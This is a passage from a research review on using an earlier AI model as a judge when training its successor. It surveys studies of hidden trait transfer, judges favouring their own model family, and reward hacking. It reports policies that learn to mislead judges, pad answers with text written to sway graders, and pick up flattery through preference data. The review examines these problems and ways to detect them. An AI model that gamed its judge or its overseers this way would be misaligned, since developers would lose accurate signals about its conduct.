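| Total push toward "elephant" | | +1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |

The same scores push one student toward elephants and another toward tigers, and don't move the third in either direction. In the real experiments, absorption before training correlated with transfer at about 0.5, so it is a useful but far from reliable predictor. Both the student's answers and its k values change during training, and the push sometimes reverses.

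#### The size of the effect

The transfers Kim and Choi detected were small, with the two students' relative probabilities for the animal names differing by roughly 2% to 18%. In the 12 combinations where they sampled actual answers, the students' choice of animal shifted in two, by less than one percentage point. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

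They then tested traits that matter more for safety. Some judges were told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and their paired judges were told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had clearly shifted in six of 12 combinations, toward the judge's trait in four and away from it in two.

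The strongest result came from a Qwen student with a harsh judge. Its average shift was about as large as the variation between pairs of students, so it was easy to detect but not necessarily large. Rude and harsh judges changed the probabilities that students gave to each answer by at most one percentage point. The researchers tested how the students described themselves, not whether they became ruder to users.

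### Successors with a different architecture

Kim and Choi also used a judge from the other model family instead of the student's own base model, so that Qwen judged Llama and Llama judged Qwen. The trait still affected the judge's scores in 45 of 46 combinations, but the judge favored different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer in any combination. They also found none in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, half of which came from the student's own family.

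This suggests that a successor with new pretraining might not absorb its predecessor's hidden preferences, even though the predecessor's scores contain them. However, the comparisons between judges used eight pairs of students per combination. By Kim and Choi's formula for statistical power, that many pairs can reliably reveal an effect only if it is at least about as large as the variation between pairs. Transfer from a student's own model was clearly stronger overall, but the comparisons could have missed small effects across families.

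Preference data in ordinary language can carry hidden traits between families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method that uses one model to select pairs from an existing dataset. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, each pair gets the weight

w = [log q(a | x, s) − log q(b | x, s)] − [log q(a | x) − log q(b | x)]

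where q is the selecting model's probability and s is an instruction such as "always agree with the user". If the model favors the preferred answer by 1.0 without the instruction and by 1.3 with it, the weight is 0.3. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest weights after adjusting for length. These pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training other models on them with DPO produces the behavior that it describes.

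Hu and colleagues repeated this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on these pairs increased flattery or misalignment in the selecting model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on randomly chosen pairs.

Two differences may explain why this worked across families when Kim and Choi's judges had no detectable effect. Different models represent the meanings of ordinary answers in similar ways, but their associations with numbers are mostly specific to each model. The method also keeps only the most useful 3% of the data, so weak signals can add up. If each pair leaned toward flattery by 0.02 standard deviations, the combined lean across 25,000 independent pairs would be about three standard deviations of the total.

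According to an interpretation in lecture notes from MIT, such effects amplify tendencies the student already has. This fits the finding that scores mostly select among existing behaviors. The risk for a developer is greatest when a predecessor chooses the training data as well as the better answer in each pair. The researchers aimed for a particular trait, though, and a predecessor without that instruction would probably select for it less effectively.

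Hidden traits can also pass between model families without anyone selecting for them. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied the public training process for OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked models factual questions, disputed the correct answers and counted how often the models gave in. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after OLMo's DPO stage, although the researchers found no examples of such sycophancy in the training data.

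Half of the main dataset paired preferred answers from a large Qwen model with rejected answers from a very small one. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate at which OLMo gave in to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Training OLMo to imitate the preferred answers from the full dataset produced less than half the increase that DPO did, because DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes the two models' answers.

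In the other half, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. Judging may have kept the increase smaller, but so may the mix of models, some of which were less prone to flattery.

It would be safer for the predecessor to compare two of the successor's answers than to pair its own answers against the successor's, as Open Character Training does.

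### Judges that give written verdicts

Most of these judges differ from the predecessor in the spreadsheet example, which reads two emails and picks the more honest one. The judges in the experiments by Magistrali and colleagues and by Kim and Choi mainly scored a text by how likely they would be to write it themselves. That likelihood reflects every association the model has with the text, most of which have no obvious role in answering a question about honesty.

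Magistrali and colleagues ran a preliminary test of written verdicts. Their judge read two number sequences, in both orders, and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They trained one student on the judge's choices and another on the reversed choices. The table shows how often the first student favored the judge's animal more than the second did.

| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
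|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scores | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Written verdict, told to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Written verdict, fine-tuned to love it | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| Written verdict, fine-tuned and told | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The preference transferred much less reliably through written verdicts. Magistrali and colleagues interpret the second row as robustness, but if there were no effect, results should be near 50%, and 0% means that the student moved the wrong way on every question. All 50 questions compare the same two trained students, so one accidental difference between them could explain the 0%. The test also makes it easier for hidden traits to transfer than ordinary judging does, because the judge had no rubric and was asked to follow its preferences.

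Coarser scores would not necessarily protect the successor from hidden traits. Kim and Choi replaced the judge's eight scores with plain ranks in two combinations and detected no change in transfer. Rounding to whole numbers doesn't remove a small bias. If a hidden preference raises an answer's underlying score by 0.02, the rounded score usually stays the same but rises by a full point in about 2% of cases, so the average increase is still 0.02. The direct scoring that Lee and colleagues used averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so it would preserve small differences exactly.

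For ordinary judging, the main unknown is whether a hidden trait affects written verdicts at all. Nobody has tested this with a rubric about conduct and a successor that writes normal answers. Until someone does, the greater concern is probably visible bias. For example, a predecessor that likes harshness may openly prefer harsh replies when its instructions allow it, which a developer can find by testing its verdicts. A developer worried about hidden traits also has a reason to ask for verdicts under a narrow rule and to avoid using the predecessor's likelihoods as rewards.

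### Checking a judge before training

If a developer knows which flaw to look for, measuring it in the models involved can be more informative than reading the data. Blank and colleagues trained students on data from 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' flattery rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

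Kim and Choi propose a check for judges that uses emission and absorption. Before training, the developer samples answers from the successor and has the predecessor score them twice, once instructed to like harshness and once to like gentleness. The developer compares the scores to see whether such a preference would affect them, then calculates whether the favored answers would push the successor toward harshness. In the tests on rudeness, harshness and persuasion, the check identified three combinations with no transfer and the direction in which the other nine began to move.

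The check cannot guarantee where training will end, because some students later reversed direction. It also measures what would happen if the predecessor preferred harshness, but not whether it does. A developer would also have to test the predecessor's own preferences and repeat the check for every trait on a list.

SALVE, the method that Hu and colleagues developed, can suggest a trait that nobody has named. It looks for the instruction that would best explain a dataset:

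1. It puts adjustable vectors in place of a model's system prompt and tunes them until the model fits the data as well as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds up several candidate versions sentence by sentence, keeping those that best fit the data.

SALVE recovered 20 instructions from number sequences generated by teacher models with a favorite animal, and 18 named the right animal. Standard methods that search directly for a prompt found none of the animals. SALVE also worked on the preference pairs selected for flattery or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced text from which another model could usually identify the trait. Randomly selected pairs almost always produced generic instructions.

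A developer could run SALVE on a sample of the predecessor's verdicts before using them. But Hu and colleagues tested it only on data they had designed to carry a hidden trait, and its output can include invented details. For example, one instruction recovered from the flattery data included a complaint about carbohydrates. A single instruction may also capture only the strongest effect, and in an aligned predecessor's verdicts that would ideally be the predecessor's good conduct.

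Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for hidden traits in the student's weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes copies of one base model on several different tasks, using data from the same teacher. A skill such as programming should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while a hidden trait should make a similar change every time. STIFLE therefore looks for changes that are consistent, even if they are small:

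direction = S⁻¹ · (average change in weights)

The matrix S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Suppose that four tasks change the weights by 5, 1, 9 and 1 units in a direction linked to programming, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in a direction linked to a trait. The average change is four times as large for programming, but dividing each average by the variance of its changes gives about 0.4 for programming and 200 for the trait. The developer can then exaggerate the change in the trait's direction, see what the model starts to talk about, and remove the change if necessary. In tests on Qwen 2.5, this method revealed and suppressed the models' favorite animals with almost no loss of skill.

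Egan and colleagues tested imitation between models with the same base, so using STIFLE on a judge would mean running several small trials on its scores. An aligned predecessor's honesty, like its flaw, should affect every task consistently, so the direction that STIFLE finds could mix the conduct the developer wants to keep with the flaw the developer wants to remove. A model with one odd preference does not pose this problem.

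## Whether a judge favours models like itself

Even without any hidden signal, a predecessor can judge its successor unfairly by giving higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Researchers call this self-preference when a judge favours its own text, and family preference when it favours text by related models, such as other versions from the same developer. A successor is usually related to its predecessor, so family preference matters more here. Related models may also share gaps in their knowledge, in which case even an impartial predecessor would miss some of the successor's errors.

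A judge that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank one another's answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the full panel also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so most of Opus's preference for its own answers reflects their quality.

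### Separating preference from quality

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, and hid which model had written each answer. Their main measure is

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges ranked them, and all eight showed this bias. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competitors, but still placed them 0.73 positions closer to first than the other judges did.

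Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. It also persisted when they removed the scoring criteria. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it contains.

A disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is right, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. But the judges cannot all be right about their own work, because the ranks they gave their own answers averaged about 3.4, while the ranks in a list of eight always average 4.5.

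*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs of answers by other models.

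Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. A developer therefore has to measure its predecessor's bias instead of assuming one. The method relies on two models to identify equally good answers, although their decisions matched those of human experts in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

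### Do judges favor their relatives?

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

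To test whether judges favour their own model family, Awuni and colleagues compared the support that different judges gave to the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would not separate bias from answer quality. On that comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair, but an impartial judge would have produced a similar pattern because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

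| Family | Own family compared with other families, same judge | Own-family judge compared with other judges, same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Qwen | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Yi | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |

With the corrected test, all four judges favored their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. This preference did not shrink when the researchers accounted for the verdicts of two human annotators, although the annotators agreed with each other on only 266 of 400 comparisons. In 55.4% of cases, the judges changed their choice when the order of the answers was reversed. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but may also hide some family preference.

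Familiarity may explain part of the preference. The judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference.

The medical study gives similar evidence. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. This average includes the model that wrote each answer, so Ansari and colleagues say it cannot show whether the other model in the family shares the preference. The 1.22 figure does allow a rough estimate. If the calculation gives both judges in a family equal weight, the family figure should be only about 0.6 when the author's sibling is impartial. The actual 1.27 implies that siblings also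 favoured the answers, by roughly 1.2 positions.

Two other studies found little sign of family preference. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four judges score simulated conversations in which seven models handled customer complaints. Each judge scored its own model 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, and favoured no other model as much. But GPT-5, the only judge with relatives among the other models, gave no significant advantage to GPT-4o and scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other judges did. All four judges gave GPT-5 the highest average score, so self-preference did not change the winner.

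In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, one from the Qwen family and one from IBM's Granite family. They checked whether newer, larger judges from each family favoured the model from their own family more than a Gemma judge did. None of the 14 comparisons established a family preference, and in the only one with a clear difference, the judge favoured its own family's model less than Gemma did. But with only 200 responses from each model, the study could have missed a small preference. Both models were also trained on text by Claude Sonnet 5, and this training may have replaced much of their family's usual style.

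Judges' preference for models from their own family looks real but uneven. In both of these studies, newer models judged older relatives, so the size of the preference when an older model judges its successor is still unknown.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores a model gets when its judge wrote its training data or is related to the model that did. A developer would create these conditions by first fine-tuning the successor on the predecessor's answers and then using the predecessor as judge.

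Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Both teachers then compared the two students. The leakage score measures how far the win rate each teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that student gets from both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that average.

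| How the judge relates to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it is not universal. The judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model, so that case resembles an older model assessing work influenced by a newer relative. The low score there is encouraging, although those judges may also have been less sensitive to style.

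Li and colleagues also tested judging as a training method. They fine-tuned Mistral on text written by people, then used DPO to train it on each teacher's verdicts. Leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's answers. Some leakage is expected even from a fair process, because training on a judge's verdicts should produce answers the judge rates highly. This is one comparison between two students, but it suggests that judging passes on less of the predecessor's style than imitation does.

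### Shared blind spots

A judge can also favor a relative because it makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. The researchers therefore count only the agreement beyond chance:

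similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also depends on whether they give the same wrong answers and how confident they are.

Nine judges marked written answers by other models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for the small Qwen model. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, both within and across model families, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

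The predecessor's false belief about reporting mistakes within a day could be an error of this kind. If both models learned it from similar pretraining text, the successor may already repeat it often, and training on the predecessor's scores would not correct it.

### What the bias would do in training

The studies of self-preference and family preference measured how models evaluate answers, but did not test the effect of training a successor on the biased scores. We can therefore only infer how these biases would affect training, and the inference depends on how the training method uses scores.

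Under GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the successor. If the predecessor gives each answer an extra point for coming from a related model, subtracting the group's average removes that point. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the differences created by a bonus that depends on how closely each answer resembles the predecessor's writing. If three answers deserve scores of 5, 6 and 7, and the worst one sounds most like the predecessor, a large enough bonus could give it the highest score.

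| Answer | Fair score | Training signal | Score with 1 added to all | Training signal | Score with 2 added to A only | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most like the judge | 5 | −1.22 | 6 | −1.22 | 7 | +0.71 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 | −1.41 |
| C | 7 | +1.22 | 8 | +1.22 | 7 | +0.71 |

With the bonus for resemblance, training encourages the worst answer as strongly as the best one and discourages the answer in between. Over many prompts, this would push the successor toward the predecessor's style, including its padding, much as training it to imitate the predecessor would.

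Training could magnify even a judge's modest preference for familiar answers, as it can magnify people's slight preference for agreeable ones. If a judge chose the more familiar of two equally good answers 56.7% of the time, training would raise the share of familiar answers from 50% to 94%, by the same calculation with β at 0.1. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Awuni and colleagues compared answers from different model families, while answers from one successor should differ less in how familiar they seem to the judge.

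A constant family bonus still matters outside training. It would distort results if the developer used the predecessor to compare its successor with another company's model, or to choose between two candidate successors when only one had learned from the predecessor's text.

### Judges from several families

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families, so that no single model's preferences decide the result. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across families and one in which one judge shared a family with one candidate. Judges from other families may also be less likely to pass on hidden traits, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer between families.

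But Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges from different companies can still make similar judgments, and Goel and colleagues report that models' errors are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

A panel also dilutes the standard that the developer wanted the predecessor to pass on. Suppose the predecessor gives the honest spreadsheet email 8 and the dishonest one 2. One outside judge gives them 6 and 5, and another, which gives credit for the convincing excuse, gives them 5 and 6. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the gap from 6 points to 2, which under the usual objective weakens the push toward honesty as much as tripling β would. Giving every judge the same constitution would help only where the text settles the question, because the outside judges would still lack the unwritten judgment that made the predecessor worth using.

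As a compromise, outside judges could check factual claims and audit a sample of the predecessor's verdicts, while the predecessor alone scores conduct. The developer could also take pairs of answers that outside judges or people consider equally good, and test whether the predecessor gives higher scores to the answers it finds more predictable.

Changing how the predecessor judges could reduce the bias without replacing its standard. Yang and colleagues asked strongly biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers to remove their distinctive style before judging. That cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, but it did not help with the GPT and Llama students, where leakage was already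 low. When the predecessor is judging conduct, rewriting could turn a vague admission in the spreadsheet email into a plain one, and the predecessor would then reward the successor for candor it had not shown.

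## When the successor is stronger than its judge

Self-preference and shared blind spots are errors that a judge makes on ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning adds another problem by changing the answers. As the successor tries new phrasings and arguments, it sometimes writes something the judge overrates, and training then makes that kind of answer more common. The result is reward hacking, in which the judge's score goes up but the conduct it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. A more capable successor might find more of these answers, so critics expect judging to fail once the successor is more capable than the judge.

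### Why reinforcement learning finds a judge's errors

Training a successor to imitate its predecessor doesn't push it to exploit the predecessor's errors as a judge. Suppose one in a thousand of the predecessor's emails blames the spreadsheet software, but in such a frank tone that the predecessor would give it top marks. A successor that copies the predecessor perfectly will write such an email one time in a thousand, however long it trains, because the imitation loss doesn't depend on how the predecessor would score the text. On-policy distillation has the same protection because it also rewards copying.

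When the predecessor acts as a judge, the successor earns the most reward by writing the frank-sounding lie. In the table, the judge correctly gives 2 points to an email that plainly blames the software and 8 to an honest one, but it gives the lie 10 points instead of the 1 it deserves. The percentages come from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, and the penalty gets weaker with each column.

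| | At the start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly blames the software | 60% | 6.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest | 39.9% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 11.8% |
| Lie that sounds frank | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Average score from the judge | 4.4 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Average score deserved | 4.4 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Early in training, the judge's error has little effect, because honest emails are common and replace the plainly dishonest ones. Once nearly every email is honest, the successor can raise its score only by lying convincingly. A developer who saw only the average score from the judge would see steady improvement throughout.

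Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this pattern with real models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a true score for every answer, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labeled the data for training other reward models and graded the policies trained on those models' scores. As a policy trained, its score from the reward model it was trained on kept rising, while its gold-standard score rose and then fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that larger reward models were exploited less, but that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited them about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues compared only those two policy sizes and noted that other internal findings contradicted the result on policy size.

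### Why a good test score isn't enough

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to language-model judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores.

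Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practiced with GRPO, using the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that predicted 6 when gpt-oss-120b had given 8 would earn 0.95.

The researchers used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. For some of the judges, the table shows how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand and how the policies trained with them turned out. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is chance.

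| Judge | Agreement on a fixed test | Policies' results according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High scores |

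The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet policies trained with the smaller judge scored far better. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained with them showed severe hacking by the end. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking.

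The fixed test was a poor guide because its answers came from existing models, which had not been trained against the judge. It measured the judge's usual error, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the largest errors in its favor, however rare they are at first. The test had 738 examples, so if one answer in a thousand could fool a judge, there would be a 48% chance that the test contained no such answers.

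The reasoning judges' success was misleading too. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave their policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently failed to do what users had asked and instead misled the judge about the quality of its answers. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to guard against this, but it still gave the answers high scores.

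The same Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues used to grade the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a standard test. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy.

These results therefore don't show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. Judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its errors too, so that both overrated the same answers. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a developer who uses one model as the judge in training and a closely related model to check the successor could mistake reward hacking for success.

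The experiment also shows that a policy doesn't have to be stronger than a judge to fool it. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, but it could make a great many attempts and received a score for each one.

### Does the gap matter, or the judge?

If weak models can exploit strong judges, the quality of the judge might matter more than the capability gap between them. Wang tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Judges from several model families marked the final answer in each solution as correct or incorrect, without an answer key.

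The table shows results for the smaller policy on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps. The judge's accuracy is the chance that it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
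| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the judges clearly improved the policy's mathematics, and the weaker ones made it much worse. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent and contained an ordinary mistake. In one, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Training with an answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so it could improve when the reward was right. The smaller policy gained little even with the key.

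In Wang's experiments, a larger capability gap between judge and policy did not always mean the judge took longer to be fooled. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of its 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 combinations, more accurate judges were generally fooled less. Size alone was a poor predictor across model families. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose 37% of the way from its starting level to 100%, while the rate for the OLMo-2 judge of the same size rose 85% of the way.

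This suggests that a developer should worry more about how well the predecessor judges than about how far ahead the successor is. But Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. The judges answered without reasoning and the training had no KL penalty, both of which probably made hacking easier.

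Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to a real succession. Their experiment resembles a previous-generation model overseeing the training of a larger new one, which they consider a natural way for AI development to proceed. They trained the policy, a supervised fine-tuned model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

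The policy trained on the judge's scores alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, so a judge can help train a model that solves more problems than the judge can. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions included text written to influence the judge rather than solve the problem. The judge's evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its parameters never changed. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, hacking began sooner.

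### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began a more hopeful line of research on what they called weak-to-strong generalization. They found that strong models trained on labels from weaker ones usually outperformed those weaker models. A strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so weak labels may be enough to indicate which task to do, and the model doesn't have to copy every mistake in them.

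*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes how this works for reward models. A weak model first learns from correct preference labels, then labels new pairs of answers for a strong model. The researchers also train a second copy of the strong model directly on the correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Burns and colleagues measured success as

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

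If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with an answer key gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%. By the same calculation, the policy trained on the judge's scores recovered about 56% of the gap between the judge's own accuracy and that peak before hacking began. Some of this gain may have come from the policy becoming more consistent rather than learning new mathematics. In Wang's experiments, policies' randomly sampled answers improved early in training, but their single most likely answers hardly changed.

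In later studies, researchers trained strong models on a weak model's preferences, which is closer to using a predecessor as judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that Tao and Li (2025) fine-tuned a weak model to predict people's preferences, had it label new pairs, and trained a stronger model on those labels with DPO. This sometimes worked as well as or better than training on human labels, which suggests that a weak model's verdicts can contain most of the information a strong model needs.

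However, the weak model labels a fixed set of answers in these studies. The strong model can learn the supervisor's systematic errors from the labels, but it can't try out new answers to find ones the supervisor overrates, as it can in online reinforcement learning. Weak-to-strong results are therefore better evidence for using a predecessor to label stored pairs than for using it to score a successor's answers throughout training. Training on stored pairs limits the search, but researchers have still found overoptimization in methods such as DPO.

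### Where judging is as hard as the work

Weak supervision can only help if the supervisor's verdicts are right more often than chance, which seems likely if judging is easier than producing. TASTE, Baig and colleagues' test of how well models judge AI safety proposals, is a clear case where it isn't. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The scores in each pair differ by at least two points, so a model had written one proposal that an expert considered much better than the other. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the better one only 60% of the time.

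More reasoning didn't reliably help. Fable 5 improved from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. This affected their explanations in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. On 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But general ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among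 the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test's figure of 77% agreement among experts is only an estimate. A more common method gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. A reader of the online summary objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 had no web search, so the judgments from both may not have been well considered.

Judging is easier when one of the options contains a definite mistake. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) made small edits to experiment designs from published papers to introduce a flaw. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder design in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Models still tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a successor could learn to produce those features.

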